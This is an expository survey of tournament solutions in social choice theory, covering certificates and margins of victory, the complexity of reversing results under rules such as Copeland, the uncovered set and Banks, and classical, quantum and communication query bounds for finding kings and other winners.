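An unseating set for *w* is a set of results such that reversing all of them makes *w* lose. A set *S* of actual results guarantees that *w* wins exactly when *S* contains at least one result from every unseating set.

To prove this, suppose first that some unseating set has no results in *S*. Reversing the results in that set leaves *S* intact and makes *w* lose, so *S* does not guarantee the win. Conversely, if *S* does not guarantee the win, then *w* loses in some completion of *S*. The results that differ between this completion and the actual tournament form an unseating set, and none of them is in *S*.

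A set that shares an element with every set in a collection is called a hitting set. The smallest certificate is thus a smallest hitting set for the unseating sets, and the margin is the size of the smallest unseating set. The proof works for any tournament solution. It also works for vote counts if *S* consists of single votes, and for certificates that a candidate loses if the sets to hit are those whose reversal would make the candidate win.

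In Example A, the minimal unseating sets for *a* under the uncovered set are nine pairs of results. Four of these pairs have no result in common:

- *a*'s win over *b* and *d*'s win over *b*;
- *a*'s win over *c* and *b*'s win over *c*;
- *a*'s win over *d* and *c*'s win over *d*;
- *b*'s win over *e* and *c*'s win over *e*.

A certificate needs at least one result from each, so it cannot have fewer than four results. The three wins of *a* and *b*'s win over *e* include at least one result from each of the nine pairs.

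A candidate with a small margin can still have a short certificate. In the circle of 101 candidates who each beat the next 50, every candidate has margin 1 under both the Copeland rule and the uncovered set, but the certificate has 5,000 results under the Copeland rule and 100 under the uncovered set.

The relation also holds in the other direction. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), which credits the underlying idea to Raymond Reiter, states that a classifier's abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive ones, and vice versa. For tournaments, this means that the margin is the size of the smallest set that includes at least one result from every minimal support. If the margin is 1, some result appears in every proof. In Example A, every proof that *b*, *c* or *e* is uncovered contains *e*'s win over *a*.

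*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard in general, but modern solvers can often do it in practice. Going through the sets that change the output can then be faster than searching for a smallest explanation directly.

Contet and colleagues describe the two problems as attack and defence. A briber looks for the cheapest results to change, while a defender looks for results to protect so that no bribe can succeed. They cite 2021 work by Chen and colleagues that found defending is generally harder.

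### Computing the margin

Some results may be harder to reverse than others, so Brill and colleagues also study a version in which each result has a weight for how hard it is to reverse, and the aim is to minimise the total weight of the reversed results. The table shows the complexity of both versions, and the entries for winners are the same in each.

| Rule | Unseating a winner | Making a loser win, equal costs | Making a loser win, different costs |
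|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | P | P | P |
| Top cycle | P | P | P |
| Uncovered set | P | *m*^O(log *m*) steps | NP-hard |
| Reaching everyone in at most 3 wins | P | P | NP-hard |
| Reaching everyone in at most *k* wins, fixed *k* ≥ 4 | NP-hard | P | NP-hard |
| Banks set | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

To unseat a Copeland winner *w*, an algorithm tries each rival *y*. It reverses *w*'s wins and *y*'s losses, starting with those that have the lowest reversal weight, until *y* is ahead. If *w* beat *y*, it considers separately whether to reverse that match, which changes the difference between their scores by two. To make a loser win, it tries every possible winning score and uses a flow network like the one for baseball elimination. The network assigns each match's win to one of its two candidates and adds the match's reversal weight to the total if that candidate actually lost.

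For the top cycle, the algorithm must cut every chain of wins from *w* to some rival, which is the standard minimum cut problem. If only chains up to a certain length count, the problem is easy when the limit is two or three wins but hard when it is four or more, until the limit is so large that it no longer matters. Reversing a result, unlike deleting it, may create a new short chain, but Brill and colleagues prove that this never happens when the cut is as small as possible.

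Even when we know that a candidate is a Banks winner, its margin is hard to compute. Given any tournament and a candidate *x*, we can add two candidates, *y* and *z*. Candidate *y* beats *z* and every original candidate that beats *x*, *z* beats every original candidate that *x* beats, and both newcomers lose their other matches, including those against *x*. Now *x* is a Banks winner, because nobody beats both *x* and *y*. If *x* was not a Banks winner in the original tournament, reversing its win over *y* unseats it; otherwise, no single reversal does. Deciding whether the margin is 1 therefore also decides whether *x* was a Banks winner in the original tournament, which is an NP-complete problem.

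Under the Slater rule, by contrast, the margin of a winner *x* is always 1, although recognising a Slater winner is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. Suppose *x* beats everybody, and let *y* be at the top of a best ranking of the others, with *r* reversals. If we reverse *x*'s win over *y*, the ranking that starts with *y*, then *x*, still has *r* reversals, while any ranking with *x* at the top has at least *r* + 1. If *x* has lost some matches, the same reversal works, because those losses only weaken *x*.

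Under the rules in the table, by contrast, a winner's margin can be as high as ⌊*m*/2⌋. It cannot be higher, because that many reversals are enough to make the strongest other candidate a Condorcet winner.

### Why a few reversals bring anyone into the uncovered set

A dominating set is a group of candidates such that every candidate outside it loses to at least one member. If a candidate *x* beats every member of a dominating set of the other candidates, then *x* either beats each other candidate directly or beats someone who does, so *x* is uncovered.

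Every tournament has a small dominating set. We can build one the same way as the list that refutes any claim to be the Condorcet winner, by repeatedly choosing a candidate who beats at least half of the others remaining. For the *m* − 1 rivals of *x*, this takes at most log₂ *m* choices. Reversing *x*'s losses to the chosen candidates makes *x* uncovered. With 1,000 candidates, nine reversals are enough even for a candidate who lost all 999 matches. The same candidate might need 998 reversals to become a Copeland winner, but only one to enter the top cycle.

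The bound cannot be much lower in general. Paul Erdős proved in 1963 that some tournaments have no dominating set smaller than a constant times log *m*. A candidate who loses to everyone in such a tournament needs at least that many reversals.

To find the exact margin, an algorithm can try all groups of at most log₂ *m* candidates for *x* to beat. It can ignore matches between two rivals, because if reversing one lets *x* reach *z* through *y*, making *x* beat *z* directly works just as well. This search takes *m*^O(log *m*) steps, more than polynomial but far less than exponential. For 1,000 candidates, there are about 2.6 × 10²¹ groups of nine, compared with 5 × 10³⁰⁰ groups of any size.

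The problem is therefore unlikely to be NP-hard, since every problem in NP would then have an algorithm with a similar running time. It is also unlikely to be in P. If we add a candidate who loses to everyone, the number of reversals that candidate needs to win equals the size of the smallest dominating set, and Nimrod Megiddo and Uzi Vishkin showed in 1988 that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such a set would have surprising consequences for satisfiability. For the Banks set, log₂ *m* reversals are also always enough, but searching through small groups does not help much, because testing whether a group succeeds is NP-complete.

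### How costs remove the shortcut

When reversals have different weights, the solution with the lowest total weight may use many low-weight reversals instead of a few high-weight ones. Brill and colleagues use this to reduce from Set Cover. Their tournament has a candidate for each set, a candidate for each element, and two more, *x* and *y*. Each set beats its own elements and loses to the other elements. Candidate *x* loses to all the sets and elements but beats *y*, and *y* beats all the sets.

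So *x* already reaches every set through *y*, and only needs to reach the elements. Reversing a set's win over *x* counts as 1, and every other reversal counts as *m*². The way to make *x* uncovered with the smallest total is therefore to let it beat a smallest group of sets that together contain all the elements.

For example, suppose each of 50 elements is in its own set. The tournament has 102 candidates, so six or fewer reversals are enough to make *x* uncovered. But any solution with so few reversals includes one with weight 10,404, while reversing all 50 sets' wins over *x* has a total weight of only 50. An algorithm that checks only small groups of reversals therefore misses the solution with the lowest total weight.

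Weighting the reversals also connects margins of victory with unfinished tournaments. We can fill in the missing results arbitrarily and give each known result a weight that exceeds the total allowed for reversals. A candidate that wins the completed tournament is then a necessary winner exactly when no allowed set of reversals makes it lose.

### Changing single votes

Papers use "weight" for two different things, reversal costs and vote counts. When weights are reversal costs, each result is either reversed or not, and the rule doesn't use the costs to choose the winner. If the rule does use the weights, as it does with vote counts, changing one vote may change the winner even if every majority stays the same. Döring and Peters study rules that use vote counts and define the margin as the number of single votes that must change for the winner to change.

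In Example B, *a* has a Borda total of 11 and *b* has 7. Each vote that moves from *a* to *b* in their direct comparison reduces the difference by two, so two votes produce a tie and a third puts *b* ahead. *c* also needs three votes to overtake *a*, and *d* needs four, so *a*'s margin is 3.

For the weighted uncovered set, *a*'s margin is the fewest vote changes that let some rival cover *a*. Candidate *b* needs one more vote to beat *a* and three more to match *a*'s five votes against *d*, four in total. Candidates *c* and *d* also need four each, so *a*'s margin is 4. Each rival's requirements concern different contests, so an algorithm can add them up.

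Döring and Peters also cover Split Cycle, which selects the candidates that are undefeated in the sense used by Stable Voting. The last two columns of the table give upper bounds on the number of votes that must change, for *m* ≥ 3.

| Rule | Unseating a winner | Making a loser win | Votes to unseat | Votes to make a loser win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | P | P | ⌊*n*(*m* − 2)/2⌋ + 1 | *n*(*m* − 2) |
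| Weighted uncovered set | P | NP-complete | ⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1 + ⌊*n*(*m* − 2)/2⌋ | (⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1) log₂ *m* |
| Split Cycle | P | NP-complete | *n* + ⌈(*m* − 2)/2⌉ | ⌈*n*/2⌉(*m* − 1) |

The small dominating set still gives an upper bound for the weighted uncovered set, but beating its members may require changing about *n*/2 votes for each member. Elsewhere, changing a single vote may create a useful go-between, so vote counts can act as weights on the reversals. The NP-hardness proof again uses Set Cover, with twice as many voters as elements. For a fixed number of voters, the bound is still a constant times log *m*, so trying all sets of vote changes up to that size takes *m*^O(log *m*) steps.

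Removing a winner is easy under this rule because only one rival has to cover it. Adding a loser to the set of winners is harder because no rival may cover it, which involves the same choice of go-betweens that makes the smallest certificates hard to find.

### Breaking ties between winners

Every member of the uncovered set has a certificate of size *m* − 1, but their margins can differ. In Example A, only *a* has the highest margin. Choosing by margin is useful because the uncovered set is often large. In a large tournament decided by coin tosses, it almost always contains everybody.

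Brill and colleagues tested this on random tournaments with 5 to 30 candidates. On average, about two members of the uncovered set shared the highest margin when coin tosses decided the results, compared with about 1.4 in three models based on voters' rankings. These averages hardly grew with the number of candidates. For the top cycle, a single candidate had the highest margin in about 73% of the tournaments, but in the rest the tied group was usually large.

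A candidate never has a higher margin than one that covers it, but it can have a higher margin than one with a higher Copeland score. Brill and colleagues give a tournament with nine candidates in which one member of the uncovered set has four wins and margin 1, while another has three wins and margin 2.

Margins cannot break every tie. If there are several Copeland winners, each has margin 1, because one more loss puts it behind the others. Brill and colleagues suggest also counting the smallest sets of reversals that unseat each winner. In Example A, *b*, *c* and *e* all have margin 1 under the uncovered set, but three single reversals unseat *b*, four unseat *c* and only two unseat *e*. By this count, *e* ranks second, behind *a*.

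## How many comparisons must be read to find a winner

Anyone who looks for a short certificate already knows the whole tournament. In other situations, the results are not known in advance and each is expensive to obtain. In *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, Palash Dey gives the example of choosing among drugs for the same disease, where a single comparison may require laboratory experiments and clinical trials.

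In the query model, an algorithm is given the candidates but none of the results. Each query names two candidates and reveals which beat the other, and the algorithm may use earlier answers to choose the next query. The model counts only queries, not other computation. The query complexity of a task is the number of queries the best algorithm needs in the worst case.

To prove that a task needs many queries, theorists imagine an opponent who makes up the results as the queries arrive. *When you come at the king you best not miss* (Lachish, Reidl and Trehan, 2022) describes this as a game between a seeker, who wants to identify a winner, and an obscurer, who tries to delay this as long as possible. The obscurer can give any answers that are consistent with some tournament.

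### Checking whether somebody beats everyone

A knockout competition can find the only possible Condorcet winner. It takes *m* − 1 queries and cannot eliminate a candidate who beats everyone. If the draw is balanced, the winner has by then played at least ⌊log₂ *m*⌋ rivals, so at most *m* − 1 − ⌊log₂ *m*⌋ matches remain to be checked. The total is

2*m* − ⌊log₂ *m*⌋ − 2.

R. Balasubramanian, Venkatesh Raman and G. Srinivasaragavan proved in 1997 that no algorithm can always use fewer comparisons. With 1,000 candidates, 1,989 of the 499,500 results are enough, about twice the 999 needed to confirm a known Condorcet winner.

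### Hiding one decisive result

Listing all the winners under most other rules requires far more queries. In the earlier circle, where each of an odd number *m* of candidates beats the next (*m* − 1)/2, all are Copeland winners. Reversing any one result makes the candidate who gains a win the only Copeland winner. An algorithm that skips even one match therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must query all *m*(*m* − 1)/2 matches. Dey proved this for the Copeland, Slater and Markov sets.

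For the uncovered set, suppose candidate *x* loses to everyone in a group *A* and beats everyone in a group *B*, each with *k* members. A member of *A* covers *x* exactly when it beats all of *B*. The obscurer lets each member of *A* win its matches against *B* until only one is left, then makes it lose that one. As long as some match between the groups is unknown, the member of *A* in that match has won all its known matches against *B*. The obscurer can still make *x* covered by letting that member win its remaining matches, or uncovered by letting *B* win every unknown match. The algorithm therefore needs *k*² queries. With 101 candidates, that is 2,500 of the 5,050 results.

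The same construction works for the Banks set if the results within *B* contain no cycle. If nobody in *A* beats all of *B*, then *x* followed by the members of *B* is a chain that no one can extend. Otherwise *x* is covered, so it cannot be a Banks winner.

For the top cycle, the obscurer uses two groups of *k* candidates. Each group contains a cycle through all its members, and the first group wins every match against the second. A single win for the second group would put every candidate in the top cycle, so the algorithm must again query all *k*² matches between the groups. These bounds, all on the order of *m*², also hold for randomized algorithms. Dey wrote the 2024 journal version with Arnab Maiti.

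These numbers are consistent with the *m* − 1 results that prove a candidate is in the uncovered set or the top cycle. Listing the winners requires settling every candidate's status, whereas a certificate concerns only one candidate, and its writer already knows which results to cite. If *x* is uncovered in the example above, the certificate needs only one loss for each member of *A*, but an algorithm may have to check all *k*² matches to find those losses.

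The task takes fewer queries if we know that the top cycle has at most *k* members. A simple variant of Dey's method for this case starts with any 2*k* candidates and queries all the matches among them. These candidates lose *k* − ½ matches on average, so at least one has lost *k* or more. Members of the top cycle lose only to one another, and therefore at most *k* − 1 times, so this candidate is not in it. The method replaces that candidate with a new one, queries the new candidate's matches against the rest of the group, and repeats until there are no new candidates left. This takes fewer than 2*km* queries. With 1,000 candidates and *k* = 5, it takes at most 8,955. The results among the remaining candidates also determine the Copeland, Slater, uncovered and Banks sets, because all their members come from the top cycle.

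### Finding one king

Finding one member of the uncovered set, or king, requires reading far fewer comparisons. The algorithms rely on a fact that Stephen Maurer published in 1980. For any candidate *v*, if *u* is a king of the tournament among the candidates who beat *v*, then *u* is a king of the whole tournament, because *u* beats *v* and *v* beats all the remaining candidates, so *u* reaches them in two wins. In Example A, the candidates who beat *d* are *a*, *c* and *e*. They form a cycle, so each of them is a king among the three and hence in the whole tournament.

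An algorithm can therefore pick a candidate, discard it together with everyone it beats, and continue with the rest. To make fast progress, it should pick candidates with many wins. Jian Shen, Li Sheng and Jie Wu published such an algorithm in 2003, and *Randomized and quantum query complexities of finding a king in a tournament* (Mande, Paraashar and Saurabh, 2023) outlines it. The algorithm queries all the matches among a group of about √*m* candidates and takes the one with the most wins. It then queries that candidate's matches against everyone else who remains, and discards the candidate and everyone it beats. It repeats this until few candidates are left, then queries all their matches.

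Each round takes on the order of *m* queries and removes at least about √*m*/2 candidates, so the total is O(*m*^(3/2)) queries. With 10,000 candidates and groups of 100, each round removes at least 51 candidates, and the algorithm reads fewer than two million of the roughly 50 million results.

Shen, Sheng and Wu also designed an obscurer that forces every deterministic algorithm to make on the order of *m*^(4/3) queries. For 10,000 candidates, *m*^(4/3) is about 215,000 and *m*^(3/2) is a million. Nobody has narrowed this gap since 2003. A closer analysis of the same obscurer cannot raise the lower bound, because Arindam Biswas, Varunkumar Jayapaul, Venkatesh Raman and Srinivasa Rao Satti showed how to find a winner against it with O(*m*^(4/3)) queries.

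### Choosing candidates at random

A randomized algorithm must return a correct answer with probability at least 2/3 on every tournament. It can pick a candidate at random instead of reading many comparisons to find one with many wins, because most candidates have enough. At most 2*k* + 1 candidates can have *k* wins or fewer, since any 2*k* + 2 candidates average more than *k* wins against one another. A random candidate therefore beats at least about a fifth of the others with probability at least 3/5.

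In each round, Mande, Paraashar and Saurabh's algorithm picks about log log *m* random candidates and queries them against everyone who remains. It then discards the one with the most wins, along with everyone that candidate beat. If every round succeeds, at most about four fifths of the candidates remain after each one, so the query counts form a geometric series that adds up to O(*m* log log *m*). Once at most √*m* candidates remain, querying all their matches takes O(*m*) more queries.

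*On the communication complexity of finding a king in a tournament* (Mande, Paraashar and colleagues, 2024) reduced the total to O(*m*) by analysing nearly the same algorithm more carefully. No algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor, because a candidate who beats everyone is the only king, and finding that candidate takes on the order of *m* queries even with randomness.

### Candidates who reach almost everyone

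Biswas and colleagues use blocks to find, without randomness, a candidate who reaches half of the others within two wins. This takes O(*m*^(4/3)) queries.

The algorithm takes any 2*k* candidates, where *k* is about *m*^(1/3), and queries all the matches among them. One of them beats at least *k* of the others. That candidate becomes the representative of a block that also contains *k* − 1 of the candidates it beat. The algorithm then removes the block and repeats the process with the remaining candidates. Each block takes about 2*k*² queries and there are about *m*/*k* blocks, for a total of about 2*m*^(4/3) queries. Querying all the matches among the *m*^(2/3) representatives takes about *m*^(4/3)/2 more. Some representative beats at least half of the others, and it reaches everyone in the blocks of those it beats in at most two wins.

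With 1,000 candidates, the blocks have ten members each. Building them takes about 19,000 queries, and comparing the representatives takes about 5,000.

Lachish and colleagues raised the fraction from 1/2 to 1/2 + 2/17, about 62%, at the cost of extra logarithmic factors. They asked whether a larger fraction was possible with about the same number of queries. In November 2026, Ismaili Alaoui, Lachish and Mande (2026), in *A King for Almost Everyone*, proved that O(*m*^(4/3)) queries are enough for any fixed fraction below one, such as 99%. Their algorithm has four steps:

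1. Before making any queries, choose at most *m*^(4/3) pairs of candidates, spread so evenly that the number of pairs between any two large groups is close to what a random choice would give. Query these pairs.
2. Divide almost all the candidates into equal groups so that, between nearly every two groups, the wins are evenly distributed. A version of Szemerédi's regularity lemma guarantees that a bounded number of groups is enough. For each such pair of groups, record which one won more of the queried matches.
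3. From each group, choose a "court" of about *m*^(2/3) members. If a group won more of its queried matches against another, then any sizeable part of its court must together beat almost everyone in the other group.
4. Query all the matches among the members of the courts. Some member beats sizeable parts of enough courts to reach almost everyone in two wins.

The last step uses a theorem that Yehuda Afek, Eli Gafni and Nati Linial proved in 2019 about two tournaments on the same candidates. For any two such tournaments, some candidate can reach each of the others by a win in either tournament, or by a win in the first followed by a win in the second. Here, one tournament comes from matches between court members and the other from the recorded results between groups.

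The exponent 4/3 comes from balancing the two batches of queries. If the first batch contains a fraction *p* of all pairs, it uses on the order of *pm*² queries. The courts then need about 1/*p* members each, so the second batch uses on the order of 1/*p*² queries. The two batches are about the same size when *p* is *m*^(−2/3). Shen, Sheng and Wu's obscurer gives a matching lower bound, because finding a candidate who reaches *t* others against it takes on the order of *t*^(4/3) queries.

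The hidden constant depends on the fraction, so the same bound no longer applies if the fraction approaches one as *m* grows. Checking whether the candidate the algorithm found happens to be a full king takes on the order of *m*² queries.

Ismaili Alaoui and colleagues describe one possible way to close the gap. Suppose the algorithm's choice *w* reached all but about *m*^(2/3) candidates. We could then check every match among these candidates and the courts with another O(*m*^(4/3)) queries. Any candidates *w* still did not reach would each beat *w* and everyone *w* beat in this smaller tournament, so a king among those unreached candidates would be a king of the whole tournament. At present, though, the algorithm may leave a fixed percentage of all candidates unreached.

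### Copeland winners and strong kings

Every Copeland winner is a king, but finding one Copeland winner takes on the order of *m*² queries, even for randomized algorithms. Mande and colleagues prove this by reversing one random result in a tournament where all candidates have the same number of wins. The candidate who gains a win becomes the only Copeland winner, so finding that candidate is essentially as hard as finding the reversed result among all *m*(*m* − 1)/2 results.

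A king may have only one win, as when *v* beats only *u* and *u* beats everyone else. Ting-Yem Ho and Jou-Ming Chang proposed strong kings in 2003 as a fairer notion. A candidate *v* is a strong king if, for every *u* that beats it, there are more two-win routes from *v* to *u* than from *u* to *v*.

Arora and Kumar (2026) give a simpler description of strong kings in *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*. If *u* beats *v*, the number of routes from *v* to *u* minus the number from *u* to *v* equals *v*'s Copeland score minus *u*'s, plus one. So *v* is a strong king exactly when no candidate with a higher Copeland score beats it. In Example A, *a* and *e* are strong kings. *e* has two wins and loses only to *b* and *c*, who also have two each. *b* and *c* are not strong kings because both lose to *a*, who has three.

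Finding a strong king is no harder than finding a Copeland winner, because every Copeland winner is a strong king. But Ismaili Alaoui and Mande (2025) proved in *Hardness of Finding Kings and Strong Kings* that it also takes on the order of *m*² queries, even with randomness. They again start from a circle in which everyone has (*m* − 1)/2 wins. A candidate *v* stops being a strong king if one of its wins is reversed, or if any of the (*m* − 1)/2 candidates who beat it gains a win. There are (*m*² − 1)/4 such reversals, or 2,550 of the 5,050 results when *m* = 101. An algorithm that has read only a small fraction of the results cannot rule out most of these reversals.

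### Quantum queries

A quantum algorithm can query many pairs in superposition. Grover's search algorithm uses this to find one marked item among *N* with about √*N* queries. It can therefore find one decisive result among *m*² with about *m* queries, and the classical lower bounds no longer apply. In October 2026, Arora and Kumar determined how many quantum queries several of the rules need. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

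| Task | Classical queries | Quantum queries |
|---|---|---|
| Find a Condorcet winner or show there is none | *m* | √*m* |
| Find one king | *m*^(4/3) to *m*^(3/2); *m* with randomness | √*m* |
| List the top cycle | *m*² | *m* |
| Find one Copeland winner | *m*² | *m*^(3/2) |
| Find one strong king | *m*² | *m*^(3/2) |
| List the uncovered set | *m*² | *m*^(3/2) to *m*² |
| List the Copeland set | *m*² | *m*² |

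The three sets are equally hard to list with classical queries. With quantum queries, the top cycle, which is the largest set, is the easiest to list, and the Copeland set, which is the smallest, is the hardest.

To find the top cycle, Arora and Kumar's algorithm first arranges the candidates in a line so that each beats the next, which takes on the order of *m* log *m* queries. The top cycle is always the initial segment of this line that ends at the first point where nobody after it beats anyone before it. The algorithm finds this point by repeatedly dividing the line in two and using quantum search to look for later candidates who beat earlier ones. In Example A, the line can be *a*, *b*, *c*, *e*, *d*. Because *e* beats *a* and *d* beats *b*, every possible dividing point has someone after it who beats someone before it, so all five candidates are in the top cycle.

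The Copeland set is harder because listing it can require exact counting. The lower bound uses a method by Andris Ambainis, which compares two collections of tournaments that an algorithm must tell apart. If reversing a single result can turn each tournament in the first collection into at least *M* tournaments in the second, and each in the second into at least *M*′ in the first, the algorithm needs on the order of √(*MM*′) queries. For the circle with one reversed result, *M* is *m*(*m* − 1)/2 and *M*′ is 1, so the bound is on the order of *m*.

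Arora and Kumar instead construct tournaments in which about half of the leading candidates have one more win than the other half. An algorithm that lists the Copeland set reveals exactly how many have the extra win. *M*, *M*′ and the bound are all on the order of *m*². GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 suggested the counting problem from which this construction developed.

Finding one Copeland winner does not require this count. An algorithm can compute a candidate's score with *m* − 1 queries, and quantum search finds the highest of *m* scores with about √*m* score computations, for a total of about *m*^(3/2) queries. To find a king, Mande and colleagues adapt their randomized algorithm to pick random candidates with quantum search and estimate their wins instead of counting them.

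### Asking about groups and sharing results

A cut query returns the number of matches that a chosen group of candidates won against candidates outside the group. Ismaili Alaoui, Lachish and Mande (2026) proved in *Directed Cut-Query Complexity of Finding a King* that a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of *m* cut queries to find a king. Querying *m* − 1 candidates one at a time gives their Copeland scores, and the last score follows because all the scores add up to *m*(*m* − 1)/2. Any candidate with the highest score is a king.

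With cut queries, a deterministic algorithm cannot safely return a king that does not have the highest Copeland score. The answers to these queries depend only on the Copeland scores, and reversing all three comparisons in a cycle of three candidates leaves every score unchanged. If a candidate does not have the highest score, a series of such reversals can make another candidate cover it. The algorithm would receive the same answers and return the same candidate, which would no longer be a king.

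Communication complexity instead counts the bits that two people, each knowing some of the results, must exchange to find a winner. Mande and colleagues proved that, for the worst division of the results and without randomness, finding a king takes on the order of *m* bits and finding a Copeland winner takes on the order of *m* log *m*. Finding a Condorcet winner, or establishing that there is none, takes only about log² *m* bits.

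The method for finding a king again uses Maurer's fact. The person who knows more of the results names the candidate with the most wins among those results, and this candidate has at least about a quarter of the possible wins. Each person then sends a list of the candidates they know to have beaten it, and the two continue with only those candidates. Each round uses at most about two bits per remaining candidate and leaves at most about three quarters of them, so the total is O(*m*) bits.
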